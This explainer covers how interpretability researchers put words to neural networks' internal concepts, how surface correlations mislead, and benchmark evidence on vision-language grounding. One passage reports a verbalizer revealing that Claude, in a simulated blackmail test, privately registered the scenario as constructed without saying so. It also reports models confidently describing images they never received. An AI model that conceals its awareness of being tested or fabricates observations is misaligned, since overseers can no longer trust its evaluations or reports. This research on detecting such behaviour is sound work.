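# Matching a model's learned perceptual concepts to words: surface correlation or grounded meaning

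## How a model's internal concepts are given words

Matching a model's learned concepts to words is part of interpretability, the study of what neural networks learn and how they compute. A network that learns from photographs or a robot's camera learns to sort its inputs into categories that no programmer specified. These categories exist in the network only as patterns of numbers, so people need them described in words to understand what they are. Researchers have found several ways to do this. Finding a word for a pattern is now fairly easy, but it is much harder to tell whether the word names what the pattern represents or something that usually appears alongside it.

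### Activations, encoders and the shapes of concepts

For every input, each unit in a network takes a numerical value, called its activation. The activations of one layer, listed in order, form a vector. If the layer has 768 units, the vector is a point in a 768-dimensional space. An embedding is a vector that represents a whole item, such as a word or an image, and an encoder is a network that turns observations into embeddings. The concept space is the space in which a network's internal vectors lie. A vector's position in this space is informative because training tends to move inputs that call for similar treatment towards nearby points.

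*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that recurs across contexts. "The colour red" is a concept, and so would be a unit that no human language has a word for. Many neurons respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated things, so researchers mostly look for concepts in patterns across a whole layer rather than in single neurons.

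The simplest such pattern is a direction. To find one for stripes, a researcher collects images with and without stripes, passes them through the encoder, and fits a flat boundary between the two groups of resulting vectors. The direction is at right angles to that boundary, and moving along it should correspond to more stripes. A vector h falls on the striped side when w·h + b > 0, where w is the direction and b is a constant. Directions work often enough that much of the field relies on them. Barez and colleagues call the idea a useful approximation and list cases where it fails.

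*Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) uses an example with four animals to show that a concept may not correspond to a single direction in a model's internal space. An imagined classifier separates tigers, lions, cows and zebras without error, and the four groups lie at the corners of a square, with tigers and zebras diagonally opposite. A straight line can cut off any one animal from the rest, but no straight line puts the two striped animals on one side and the two plain ones on the other. The network therefore has no single direction for stripes, even though it keeps striped and plain animals in separate clusters. The paper instead represents a concept as a region with a curved boundary, which for stripes is drawn around the places where striped examples heavily outnumber plain ones.

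In *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023) tested cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors's idea that natural concepts form convex regions, meaning that whatever lies between two members is also a member. They took pairs of inputs that a network assigns to the same class, marked ten evenly spaced points on the line between their internal vectors, and ran the remaining layers from each point to check whether the network still assigned that class. A second measure followed paths through neighbouring data points instead of straight lines. They found approximate convexity in models of images, sound, human movement, text and medical scans. In the last layer, the straight-line result is guaranteed because the final linear classifier can only produce convex regions, so the finding is more informative in earlier layers.

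Clusters are even easier to find. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026), a study of image generators, used fifty prompts per concept that differed only in the concept word. The resulting activations formed clusters, with related concepts close together. The concepts came from three domains chosen to be distinct (animals, vehicles and architecture), so the result doesn't show how common such clusters are. The background survey in *Capsule Lens* (2026) covers work that found other shapes, such as circles formed by the days of the week and the months of the year.

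How a model represents a concept limits what a word for it can mean. A word assigned to a direction implies that inputs can have more or less of the named property, whereas a word assigned to a cluster implies only that the model groups those inputs together, possibly for a reason other than the one the word suggests.

### Labels, and a map into a labelled space

The most direct way to attach a word is to label a unit or a direction. A person looks through the images that activate a neuron most, notices that they all show wheels, and writes down "wheel". Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, automated this with CLIP, a pair of networks from OpenAI, one for images and one for text, trained to place a picture and its caption close together in a shared space. For each neuron, they collect the image patches that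 activate it most (thirty is enough), average the patches' CLIP vectors, and pick the word from a prepared list whose vector is closest in direction to that average. If no word is close enough, the neuron gets no label. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) first sorts a neuron's most activating images into clusters, then proposes labels for each cluster separately, because one neuron may have several functions.

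These methods score a label by how well it matches the activations over a set of inputs. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) formulates a common criterion: a neuron represents a concept if its activation can classify that concept. The same framework covers directions as well as single neurons. But if wheels and roads always appear together in the inputs, the labels "wheel" and "road" will score similarly.

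In *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023) describe a method that doesn't need example images for each word. They start with an image encoder trained without text. They run the photographs of ImageNet, a large collection sorted into a thousand classes, through both this encoder and CLIP's image encoder to get two vectors for each photograph. Then they fit a linear map from the first encoder's space to CLIP's, choosing the matrix W and the shift b that minimize the average squared distance ‖Wᵀf(x) + b − g(x)‖², where f(x) is the first encoder's vector for image x and g(x) is CLIP's. They keep the map linear to limit how much it can change the content. They can then use CLIP's text encoder to turn any phrase it accepts into a vector, and compare that vector with the mapped images by the angle between them. This kind of method is a lens,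 meaning that it reads an internal vector by comparing it with vectors whose words are known.

One of their demonstrations uses the phrase "in a tree". They ranked the ImageNet classes by average similarity to the phrase, and the top classes were ones that often appear in trees. Within a class, the most similar images prominently showed a tree and the least similar ones did not. This second result is stronger evidence, because if the phrase had matched only the kind of object, images of the same kind would have scored alike wherever the object was. It still doesn't show whether the vector reflects the tree itself, the leaves, or the kind of background found in photographs of treetops.

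Accuracy varied widely by task. On a task with 17 coarse categories of ImageNet objects, encoders trained without labels of any kind reached 85% accuracy through the map. On handwritten and house-number digits, most encoders barely beat chance. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that this is because nothing in ImageNet requires a network to tell digits apart. The failure is somewhat reassuring, since a linear map can rearrange distinctions that an encoder already makes but can hardly create new ones. Results for colour were inconsistent. Most of the encoders beat CLIP itself at naming plain swatches, though the test had only eleven images, but colour words were the least reliable attributes for objects in photographs. So a word can fit a direction well in one setting and badly in another. In one example from the same experiments, a classifier built on these attributes mistook a truck for a ship,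 and the attribute that most favoured "ship" was blue, perhaps because of the sky. That explanation is plausible, but it depends on one of the unreliable colour words.

The mapping can also be used to find words for a model's vectors. Moayeri and colleagues took the vector that a trained classifier uses to recognise each class, mapped it into CLIP's space, and had a text generator produce one word for it. Paid raters then saw a collage of images from the class and judged whether the word was relevant. They accepted over 92% of the words for each of three networks. These ratings measure how well the words fit the images, not how well they describe the vectors they were generated from.

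### Letting a frozen language model describe the input

A label is a word or short phrase, usually from a prepared list. To generate whole sentences, researchers attach a language model and often freeze it, so that the weights it learned from text do not change.

A language model first turns each piece of text into an embedding. A vector from another source can replace an embedding if it has the right length and lies in a region the model can use. An interface layer, also called a projector or adapter, is a small trained map that converts vectors to meet these conditions. In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022) used a single linear layer between an image encoder and GPT-J, a text model with six billion parameters. They hypothesized that the two networks' concepts are equivalent up to a linear transformation. *Grounding Language Models to Images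 for Multimodal Inputs and Outputs* (2023) keeps both the image encoder and the language model frozen and trains linear layers to translate between them in both directions.

Given a photograph of a dog on grass, the encoder turns the pixels into one or a few vectors. These may contain patterns for dog, grass, fur or daylight, but they contain no words. The interface layer multiplies and adds the numbers to produce new vectors of the length that the language model takes as input. These go where the embeddings of a text's opening words would go, though they need not match the embedding of any actual word. The language model processes them like any other opening and assigns every word piece in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. It outputs "a", then "dog", then "on", then "grass", adding each word to the input before predicting the next.

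The interface layer learns this from captioned photographs. Early in training, the language model's output has little to do with the picture. Whenever the language model gives the true caption a low probability, the training procedure traces the error back through the frozen model and adjusts only the layer. After enough captions, the layer turns image vectors into inputs that the language model tends to follow with fitting words.

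The word "grass" in that caption could have come from the image or from the language model. Perhaps the encoder's vector contained grass and the interface layer passed it on. Or perhaps only "dog" got through, and the language model added the grass because its training text includes many dogs on lawns. The caption would be the same either way, so it can't show which happened. *Visually Grounded Language Learning* (Suglia, Konstas and Lemon, 2023) reports a similar problem in the first release of a well-known set of questions about images. A bias in the dataset let models answer from one modality alone, or even from a few words of the question, and researchers had to rebalance it. The usual safeguard is a blind control, which gives the same language model the same test without the image.

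### Letting a language model describe the activations

A verbalizer is a language model that receives the activations of the model under study and writes a description of them. It is often a copy of that model. As with an interface layer, the activations enter as vectors where text would normally supply them. The verbalizer's text is meant to describe the state that a photograph or other input produced in the network, whereas a caption describes the photograph itself.

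One early version, Patchscopes, needs no extra training. Barez and colleagues explain it with a short prompt that lists pairs in which each item maps to itself (cat to cat, 135 to 135, hello to hello) and ends with a question mark. A researcher replaces the model's internal vector at the question mark with the vector of interest. The model then continues the pattern, and the researcher treats the word it produces as a reading of the vector. Because the model has not been trained on vectors inserted this way, the reading can lose or distort the vector's information.

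Later methods train a model to describe activations in words. LatentQA trains on activations paired with questions and known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, do not use known answers. Their verbalizer describes an activation, a second model tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone, and the verbalizer gets a higher reward the closer the rebuilt vector is to the original. They acknowledge that this objective does not require the text to be readable, or even related to the activation's content. The text stays in ordinary English because the verbalizer starts from a suitable initialization and is penalized for drifting from it.

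### True of the scene, true of the concept

A description is true of the scene if the things it mentions are there, but to be true of the concept it must pick out what the internal state is about. What "about" fully requires is a question for theories of meaning. At a minimum, the word should fit what the state responds to, even when the things that usually appear alongside it are missing, and should fit the state's role in the rest of the computation. Barez and colleagues similarly define a feature as the internal structure that corresponds to a concept, and require that its activation both predict the concept and causally affect behaviour that involves it.

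A word can be true of the scene, the model's concept, both or neither. If the dog photograph strongly activates a direction in the encoder that responds to grass whether or not a dog is present, "grass" is true of both the scene and the concept, while "dog" is true only of the scene. A labelling method could easily still choose "dog" if most of the grassy photographs in the data also had dogs in them. That match would be a surface correlation, one that holds only because something else accompanies both word and concept. "Frisbee", which a language model might add because frisbees and dogs are often mentioned in the same sentence, is true of neither. If the dog is white and woolly, the encoder may instead produce the vector it normally produces for sheep. "Sheep" would then be false of the photograph but true of the concept, and the label would be useful to anyone trying to repair the encoder.

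Some states may also have no accurate short description, since a network's concept need not match any human word. SemanticLens can leave a neuron unlabelled, but a language model that must write a description will produce one even when none is accurate.

A caption for a holiday picture only needs to match the scene, but a description used to check a system must match the system's internal concept. The easiest check, comparing the description with the scene, can't establish that. If a car's camera faces a pedestrian and the description mentions one, the word may have come from word patterns the language model learned, while the vector sent to the brakes contains no information about a pedestrian. Dreyer and colleagues used their labels to compare a skin-cancer classifier with the ABCDE rule, a checklist doctors use for suspicious moles. Such an audit depends on accurate labels. If a neuron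 labeled "irregular border" responds instead to something that often appears beside such moles in the training photographs, the classifier passes the audit and then fails on patients whose photographs lack it.

A description of a model's intentions can't be checked against a photograph. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which announced the verbalizer built by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, describes a simulated test in which the company's model Claude had an opportunity to blackmail an engineer. Claude did not write that it suspected a test, but the verbalizer's text for its activations included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Anthropic acknowledges that invented details about the input are easy to catch by rereading the input, but that claims about internal reasoning are harder to verify. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without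 Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that the state behind such a sentence might be a belief about being tested, or might only encode that the prompt looks artificial or is formatted like a benchmark. They worry that a regulator could treat such a sentence as testimony, and the absence of one as proof of innocence.

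## When a word only correlates with a concept

Šekrst and Geld worried that a state described as suspicion might only encode how a prompt looks. The same doubt applies to much simpler concepts, where the facts are easy to check. With fruit, for example, one can count exactly how often a surface correlation makes a wrong label look right.

Suppose a network that processes pictures of fruit has a unit that responds only to red. In a test set of 1,000 scenes, the fruit is ripe and red in 450, unripe and green in 450, ripe and green in 50, and unripe and red in 50. A researcher looks through the 500 scenes that activate the unit, sees ripe fruit in 450 of them, and labels the unit "ripe". The label matches the unit's activity in 90% of the test set, but it is wrong in all 100 scenes where the fruit is ripe and green or unripe and red.

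If the mix changes to 250 scenes of each kind, the unit works exactly as before, but the label fits only 500 scenes, or 50%, no better than a coin flip. The label's accuracy always equals the share of scenes in which colour and ripeness agree, so the 90% reflected the fruit in the test set and was little evidence about the unit.

A second unit might respond to ripeness itself but err at random in one scene out of ten. Like the redness unit, it would score 90% on the original scenes, but it would still score 90% on the balanced ones. Overall accuracy on the original scenes can't distinguish the two units, but examining their errors could, because the redness unit's errors all fall on red unripe fruit and green ripe fruit.

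The researcher could also have tried the word "red", which fits all 1,000 scenes. But a labelling method that picks from a prepared list, as SemanticLens does, can only pick "red" if the list contains it. If every ripe fruit in the data were red and every unripe one green, "ripe" and "red" would both score 100%, and more data of that kind would not help choose between them. There is also a philosophical problem about what a state represents when it responds to two things at once.

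### Three sources of false success

The redness unit is a confounded feature. It is a real internal state of the network, but it relates to the word only through something that tends to occur alongside what the word names.

A description can also succeed because of the language model's own expectations, which might lead it to mention grass when describing any dog. People seldom write about unripe strawberries, so the model may well call a bowl of strawberries ripe without any information about their ripeness, and it will often be right.

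A match may also be right about the broad category but wrong about the specific word. Suppose a unit responds to any kind of fruit but is described as "ripe pear". If the researcher tests the description by comparing fruit scenes with street scenes, "ripe pear" will do very well, but so would "apple". This error comes from testing against alternatives that are too easy to rule out. It can occur together with the other errors, for instance when a language model fills in the most common fruit because the vector contained only "fruit".

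### Four tests

A researcher can break the correlation by testing on scenes where features that usually occur together do not. The redness unit's accuracy falls to 50% on equal numbers of all four kinds of fruit, and to zero on the mismatched kinds alone. If a unit stays accurate on these tests, the researcher can rule out colour as the explanation, but not another correlated feature that nobody varied, such as size.

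The blind control removes the picture or the internal state and keeps everything else the same. Half of the fruit in the original scenes is ripe, so a language model that always answered "ripe" would score 50%, well below the redness detector's 90%. The control would correctly show that information from the picture gets through, but it would not show that the information is about colour.

In an intervention, the researcher changes the network's internal state directly while the picture stays the same. Suppose the network controls a fruit-picking robot, and the researcher turns up the redness unit while the camera faces a green, unripe apple. If the written description changes to "ripe", the description depends on the unit. If the robot picks the apple, its decision also depends on the unit. But a robot that learned mostly from red ripe fruit would probably pick by redness, so a unit that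 responded to ripeness would produce the same result. Interventions show how a state affects the rest of the network, but not what activates it. On the original scenes, the redness unit could therefore predict the concept and affect behaviour that involves it, as Barez and colleagues require of a feature, and still have the wrong label.

New combinations put known concepts together in ways that the training data did not. A ripe plum, for example, is purple, so the redness unit would stay inactive. Scenes with two fruits are harder. A ripe red apple beside an unripe green pear contains the same colours and kinds of fruit as an unripe green apple beside a ripe red pear. A unit that responds to red anywhere in the scene is equally active for both, so it can't support the statement that the apple is ripe.

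### Answering from the question alone

Much of the evidence on these failures comes from vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, examined VQA, a set of 614,000 questions about photographs. "Tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions that began "What sport is". Answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a" would have been right 87% of the time, because the question writers could see the picture and mostly asked about things in it.

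Goyal and colleagues reduced this correlation by pairing each question with a second picture. A worker saw 24 pictures similar to the original and picked one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. A model that receives only the question gives the same answer both times, so it must get at least one of the two pictures wrong. Workers found no suitable picture for 22% of the questions. Photographs of bananas that aren't yellow, for example, are hard to find.

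A question-only model trained on the original data scored 48.2% on the original test and 41.4% on the balanced one. A similar model that also used the pictures scored 54.4% on the original test, so the pictures added only about six points. The best model with pictures fell from 60.4% on the original test to 54.2% on the balanced one, which suggests that it also relied on regularities in the questions. Balancing did not remove all of these regularities. *Quantifying and Alleviating the Language Prior Problem in Visual Question Answering* (2019) reports that "2" was still the answer to 27% of the "how many" questions in the balanced training set, down from 39% in the original dataset.

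Those models are obsolete, but much newer ones behave similarly. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) ran a blind control on four commercial models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, using six picture and video benchmarks. Without any images, the models kept on average 70–80% of their accuracy with them. That ratio somewhat overstates the problem because it does not subtract the accuracy expected from guessing. For example, one benchmark consists of yes-or-no questions about medical scans. If a model scored 70% on it with images, random guessing would score 50%, or 71% of the model's accuracy.

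They also took a text-only language model with three billion parameters, small by current standards, and trained it on the questions and answers of a chest X-ray benchmark with the images removed. On questions held back from training, it beat all the commercial models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average, which guessing can't explain. Its written explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones.

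Models also describe images they have not been given. Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 questions about images, left the images out and gave no hint that anything was missing. On average, the models they tested confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. When they asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose patients from scans they had not provided, its common answers included heart attacks and melanoma.

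The result of a blind control depends on how the researcher runs it. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess, it scored lower on all three benchmarks they tried than when they left the image out without saying so. A control that announces the missing image can therefore underestimate how well a model can do from the text alone. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) proposes a tougher control, which trains a blind model on part of a benchmark's questions and tests it on the rest. This training raised the blind score by 17.9 points on a benchmark with templated questions. It helped little on MMMU, which depends more on knowledge, but GPT-4o could already answer 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions there without the image.

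Deleting the questions that models can answer without the image introduces a distortion of its own. Asadi and colleagues removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly this way, which left about a quarter of each benchmark. GPT-5.1's accuracy on questions about microscope images then fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the roughly 20% that random answers would score on these five-option questions. By removing the questions whose text points to the right answer, the filter had left those whose text points to a wrong one. Asadi and colleagues warn against treating the new scores as absolute measures.

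Some tests are hard to pass in the blind control. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a model passed 53.6% of 522 tasks with the images and 6.6% without them, and it passed only four tasks on all three blind attempts. One of its lucky answers was to a question about what had created the muddy channel that rescue workers were clearing. Without the picture, the model named a flash flood and cited torn-away banks with exposed roots, which happened to be in the picture. A judge who compared that text with the scene would have accepted it.

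Even when a model depends on the image, it may not have learned from images. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) reports an experiment that trained a model on questions about pictures, either with the real pictures or without any. When tested with pictures, the model trained without them improved 57% as much as the one trained with them. When tested without pictures, neither improved by more than five points. Better answer formatting doesn't seem to explain this, since a similar pattern held on questions where the original model already gave a usable answer.

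The blind control also doesn't show what happens when the picture contradicts the language model's expectations. A model could use the picture and still give the answer that the text alone suggests, which is why *Mirage Probes* (2026) treats the comparison of answers with and without the image as only a proxy. Altered pictures give more direct evidence. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), five models counted the legs of birds with three legs and mammals with five, and were right 2.12% of the time. Thin legs are hard to see, and the models did slightly worse on birds, but if that were the only problem, their wrong answers should vary. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) found that nearly all the models it tested on altered images mostly gave the answer that would normally be correct, rather than a refusal or a vague answer.

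Training can reduce unsupported answers. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) paired questions with blank or wrong pictures and trained models to decline them. Across ten base models, the share of these questions that the models answered fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. The remaining errors involved wrong pictures that were genuine and of the right kind, so the models could still mistake a picture in the same broad category for the correct one. They also began to decline some questions that came with the correct picture.

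### Word order and who does what

A caption can name everything in a picture and still be false if it gets the relations between those things wrong. *Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) tests whether models can detect such errors. Each of its 400 items has two pictures and two captions that use the same words in a different order. In one item, the first caption puts a tree inside a shopping cart and the second puts the cart inside the tree. The model scores how well each caption fits each picture, giving four scores per item. An item counts towards the group score only if both correct pairs score higher than both wrong pairs. Random scores would pass one time in six, since there are six equally likely choices for which two of the four are highest. A model that ignored the pictures could never pass, because it would give each caption the same score for both pictures.

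On Winoground, crowd workers reached a group score of 85.5%. The best model reached 14.5% and CLIP 8.0%, both below the chance level of 16.7%. On items whose two pictures came from the same photo series, most models scored zero because they rated one picture higher whatever the caption. Their difficulty may therefore have been telling similar pictures apart rather than handling word order. Many items also test more than word order. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites an analysis in which 19.5% of the items required complex reasoning and 12.5% contained unusual text.

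*When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) introduced a larger and narrower test called ARO, with over 50,000 cases. In many of them, a model must choose between a caption such as "the horse is eating the grass" and its reversal, so chance is 50%. On relations expressed by verbs, CLIP scored 61% and BLIP, another vision-language model of the time, scored 56%. In a separate task, models had to match properties to objects, for example by choosing whether the cat is crouched and the door open or the other way round. BLIP scored 88% and CLIP 62%.

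Yuksekgonul and colleagues also explained why earlier evaluations had missed the problem. The usual test asks a model to find the caption that belongs to a photograph among captions for other photographs. When they shuffled the words in every caption, most models did only slightly worse. The words "horse", "grass" and "eating" are enough to identify the right caption in any order, because few of the other captions describe a horse eating grass. CLIP's training has the same form as this test, so it did little to teach the model word order.

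ARO is also flawed, because some of its wrong captions can be ruled out without the picture, such as one in which grass eats a horse. In *SugarCrepe*, Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave ARO's captions, without the pictures, to a grammar checker and to Vera, a text model that rates how plausible a statement is. Vera scored 61.7% on relations and 82.6% on properties, while a standard CLIP model with the pictures scored 51.1% and 61.3%. Across three benchmarks, text-only models beat every CLIP model on nine of ten tasks. CLIP's low scores still count as failures, since it failed to use even the clues in the text, but high scores are now hard to interpret. BLIP's 88% on properties, for example, is only about five points above Vera's score without pictures.

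Hsieh and colleagues replaced the false captions with fluent ones written by ChatGPT, checked by hand that they were false, and selected items so that neither text-only model could score above 50%. On this test, called SugarCrepe, *Where Does Composition Break?* (Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues, 2026) reports 81.0% for CLIP and 94.7% for Qwen3-VL-8B, a generative model that reads the picture and the caption together.

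Winoground scores have diverged in the same way. *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* (2025) reports a group score of 10.75% for SigLIP 2, a newer CLIP-type model. Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Test-Time Matching*, report 69.75% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Bhattacharya (2026), in *Inference-Time Structural Reasoning for Compositional Vision-Language Understanding*, reports 62.8% for the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B.

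| System | Winoground group score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 85.5% | Thrush and colleagues |
| Random scores | 16.7% | Thrush and colleagues |
| CLIP | 8.0% | Thrush and colleagues |
| VinVL, the best model in 2022 | 14.5% | Thrush and colleagues |
| SigLIP 2 | 10.75% | *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* |
| GPT-4.1 | 69.75% | Zhu and colleagues |
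| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 62.8% | Bhattacharya |

(Bhattacharya puts chance at 6.3%, which is what one gets by multiplying two scores of 25% as if they were independent. They aren't, and one in six is the correct figure.)

Models that compute one vector for the picture and another for the text, then compare the two, have stayed below chance on this test. Labelling methods that rely on CLIP may therefore name objects well but handle a concept such as "surrounded by" poorly. The title of *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) suggests that the structure is present within each encoder but is lost in comparisons between pictures and text. If so, an encoder could represent a relation that a CLIP-based method cannot name.

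Zhu and colleagues argue that the group score understates models' ability. They instead add up the scores for each of the two possible pairings and count an item as correct if the right pairing has the larger total. Under this rule, GPT-4.1 reaches 91.4%, and SigLIP-B16, a model of CLIP's type, rises from 10.25% to 67%. But chance is now 50%, so part of the increase comes from the rule being easier to satisfy by guessing. The rule also relies on knowing that each caption belongs to exactly one of the pictures. A researcher with a single internal state and a list of candidate words lacks this information, as did the crowd workers, who judged one picture with one caption at a time.

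In another experiment, Bhattacharya swapped the subjects and objects in the captions while keeping the original answers. A model that tracks who does what should do badly on this test. The group score of Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 62.8% to 43.0%, while CLIP's fell only slightly, from 9.0% to 7.5%. The larger drop is good evidence that Qwen3-VL-8B uses subject and object roles. Its remaining 43% is harder to interpret, because a swap may not change the meaning of every caption.

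Gandhi and colleagues test whether a model can recognise the parts of a caption separately from whether it can handle them together. They test it on a short statement ("There is a sofa in the image", with "chair" as the false version), then make the same substitution inside a long caption about the same picture. CLIP got 69.5% of the short statements right and lost 2.3% of that accuracy in the long captions, while Qwen3-VL-8B got 89.8% right and lost only 0.2%. CE-CLIP, a version of CLIP with extra training on near-miss captions, gained more on SugarCrepe than any other variant they tested, but its drop in accuracy on the long captions grew to 3.7%, so its better score came from recognising the parts. However, the false captions always introduce a new word, so a model insensitive to word order could still do well on them.

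### Human concepts also come from correlations

People also learn words from features that occur together. A child learns "ripe" from strawberries that are red, soft and sweet, and never sees ripeness apart from such features. If learning from a correlation disqualified the redness detector, it would also disqualify the child.

So learning from correlations can't itself be the problem. One difference is that the child has several cues and can weigh them against each other when they disagree. If a red strawberry turns out hard and sour, she can decide that it isn't ripe despite its colour. The redness detector can't make that correction because it uses only colour. This is also why tests on mismatched cases are so informative, for people as much as for networks.

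It also matters why the correlation holds. Strawberries turn red as they ripen, so redness still goes with ripeness when the farm, season or camera changes. Suppose the ripe fruit in a dataset mostly lay on wooden tables because the photographer preferred them. A wood detector labelled "ripe" might score as well as a red detector on those pictures, but it would fail on pictures by photographers without that preference.

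Even a correlation with a good causal basis can fail. Some figs are green when ripe, and a red lamp makes any fruit look red. So how good a correlation has to be depends on where people will rely on the word. On a farm that grows one red variety under steady light, a redness detector could sort the crop well for years, and the label "ripe" would do no harm until the farm planted a variety that stays green.

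## What grounded meaning requires

A redness detector's state might mean "red" or "ripe". A farmer can rely on the detector without deciding which, but labeling the state correctly requires an account of what makes an internal state about one thing rather than another. Philosophers developed such accounts for animals and people, and now disagree about whether these accounts also fit neural networks.

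### Two arguments that form alone is not enough

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from nothing but a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Every entry leads to more characters, whose entries lead to others, and the learner never finds out what any of them stands for. His argument runs roughly as follows:

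1. A purely symbolic system handles its symbols only by their shapes, according to rules.
2. Inside such a system, only more symbols are available to explain a symbol.
3. A chain that runs only from symbol to symbol never settles what any of them refers to.
4. If people still find the symbols meaningful, the meaning comes from their own heads.

So a system with meaning of its own must connect at least some symbols to the world by something other than symbols. Harnad proposed two kinds of sensory representation that could do this. Iconic representations are copies of the patterns that objects cast on the senses, and they are enough to tell two horses apart. Categorical representations keep only the features that reliably distinguish horses from things that might be mistaken for them, which is sufficient for identifying a horse. The names of these categories are the elementary symbols, and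 other words can build on them. For example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes could identify a zebra at first sight after hearing that it is a horse with stripes.

Harnad thought that neural networks could learn the categorical representations from examples and feedback, much as an image classifier does. But the network only has to categorize the examples it has been given so far. A feature that happens to work on those examples would qualify until it failed on a new one, so his proposal doesn't by itself rule out surface correlations.

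Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, applied Harnad's worry to language models. In their thought experiment, two English speakers on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus that knows no English taps the cable, learns to predict one islander's replies, then cuts the cable and answers in that islander's place. Small talk goes well. When the other islander describes a catapult for coconuts, the octopus can only send the sort of praise that followed similar messages before. When a bear attacks her and she asks how to make a weapon from sticks, it has no help to offer. The argument behind the story has three premises:

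1. Meaning is a relation between linguistic forms, such as sounds or marks, and something outside language, namely what speakers intend to communicate.
2. The octopus has access only to forms, and so does a language model whose only training is to predict text.
3. Forms alone do not contain enough information to recover that relation, however many of them there are.

So neither the octopus nor the model learns meaning. Bender and Koller also predicted that the octopus's use of language would eventually reveal its lack of understanding. They sent the bear message to the 2019 model GPT-2, which replied "You're not going to get away with this!" Current models answer such questions sensibly, so the prediction now looks wrong. The third premise doesn't depend on that prediction, since a perfect mimic might still mean nothing by its words. But if no conversation could expose the mimic, the argument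 that it means nothing has to rest on a theory of meaning.

The argument also covers less than people sometimes suppose, because it no longer applies once captions pair pictures with text. Bender and Koller describe a system trained on English text and a large collection of photographs, with no link between them, that is then asked how many dogs in a picture are jumping. They call the test ridiculous because the training left out the link it requires. An image encoder and a frozen language model also lack this link before anyone connects them, though some researchers think the matching geometry of the two spaces could supply it. Bender and Koller accept that a system could learn meaning from text with added grounding data, to the extent that the data represent what speakers intended.

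### Five kinds of grounding

In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (preprint 2023, journal version 2026), philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière apply Harnad's question to vectors. Symbols in older AI systems were arbitrary, whereas a language model gives similar words nearby vectors. That doesn't solve the problem, because nearness is still only a relation among vectors. They also note that researchers use "grounding" for at least five different relations.

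| Kind of grounding | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | An internal state and something in the world | A state is about dogs |
| Sensorimotor | A word's representation and sensory or motor representations in the same system | "Dog" goes with an image of a dog |
| Relational | A word's representation and those of other words | "Dog" goes with "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | Two speakers' interpretations of what they say | The speakers make sure they both mean the animal |
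| Epistemic | A word and a store of information | A program looks up facts about dogs |

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue by elimination that only referential grounding answers Harnad's question. The other kinds of grounding tie a representation to other representations, which leaves open how any of them connects to the world. They allow a partial exception for words such as "and", whose meaning may consist entirely of the inferences they permit.

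The elimination counts against Harnad's own remedy, which they class as sensorimotor. Linking "horse" to an image of a horse helps only if the image representation is already about horses. Harnad did say that a causal connection ties sensory representations to objects, so he and they agree that some causal connection is needed but disagree about whether it is enough.

CLIP's shared space for pictures and captions gives sensorimotor grounding in this sense, as they point out. So if a labelling method matches a neuron's images to the nearest word in CLIP's space, what its labels mean depends on what CLIP's own vectors are about, which is an open question.

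### Information and selection

Coelho Mollo and Millière set two conditions for referential grounding, taken from mainstream theories of how mental states get their content. Under the information condition, a state must carry information about the thing it refers to because of a causal connection to it, as smoke carries information about fire. The system must also use the state for the information it carries. Every effect carries information about its cause, so without this requirement nearly everything would represent something.

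Unlike information alone, a representation can be wrong. Smoke usually indicates fire, but when a stage machine produces smoke without a fire, the smoke isn't an error. Neurons in the visual cortex that detect edges also become active for some optical illusions where there is no edge, and this counts as a mistake because their function is to detect edges.

The selection condition explains where such a function comes from. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because pumping blood helped earlier animals survive, which is why hearts still exist. Similarly, a state has the function of carrying information about edges if it persists because it carried that information. The selection can happen through evolution or through learning within one system's lifetime. These theories are called teleosemantic, from the Greek word for purpose.

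Coelho Mollo and Millière think a language model trained only on text can meet the information condition indirectly, because people write about the world and their writing carries information about it. Similarly, most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can still think about it because they learned of it from others.

The selection condition is harder to meet, since the training task is to predict text. Their main argument concerns preference tuning, in which people compare pairs of answers and developers train the model to favour the preferred ones. If those people always prefer the more truthful answer, training strengthens internal states that help produce true answers, and whether an answer is true depends on the world. A model that sometimes makes mistakes can still meet the condition, as long as its states have the function of getting things right.

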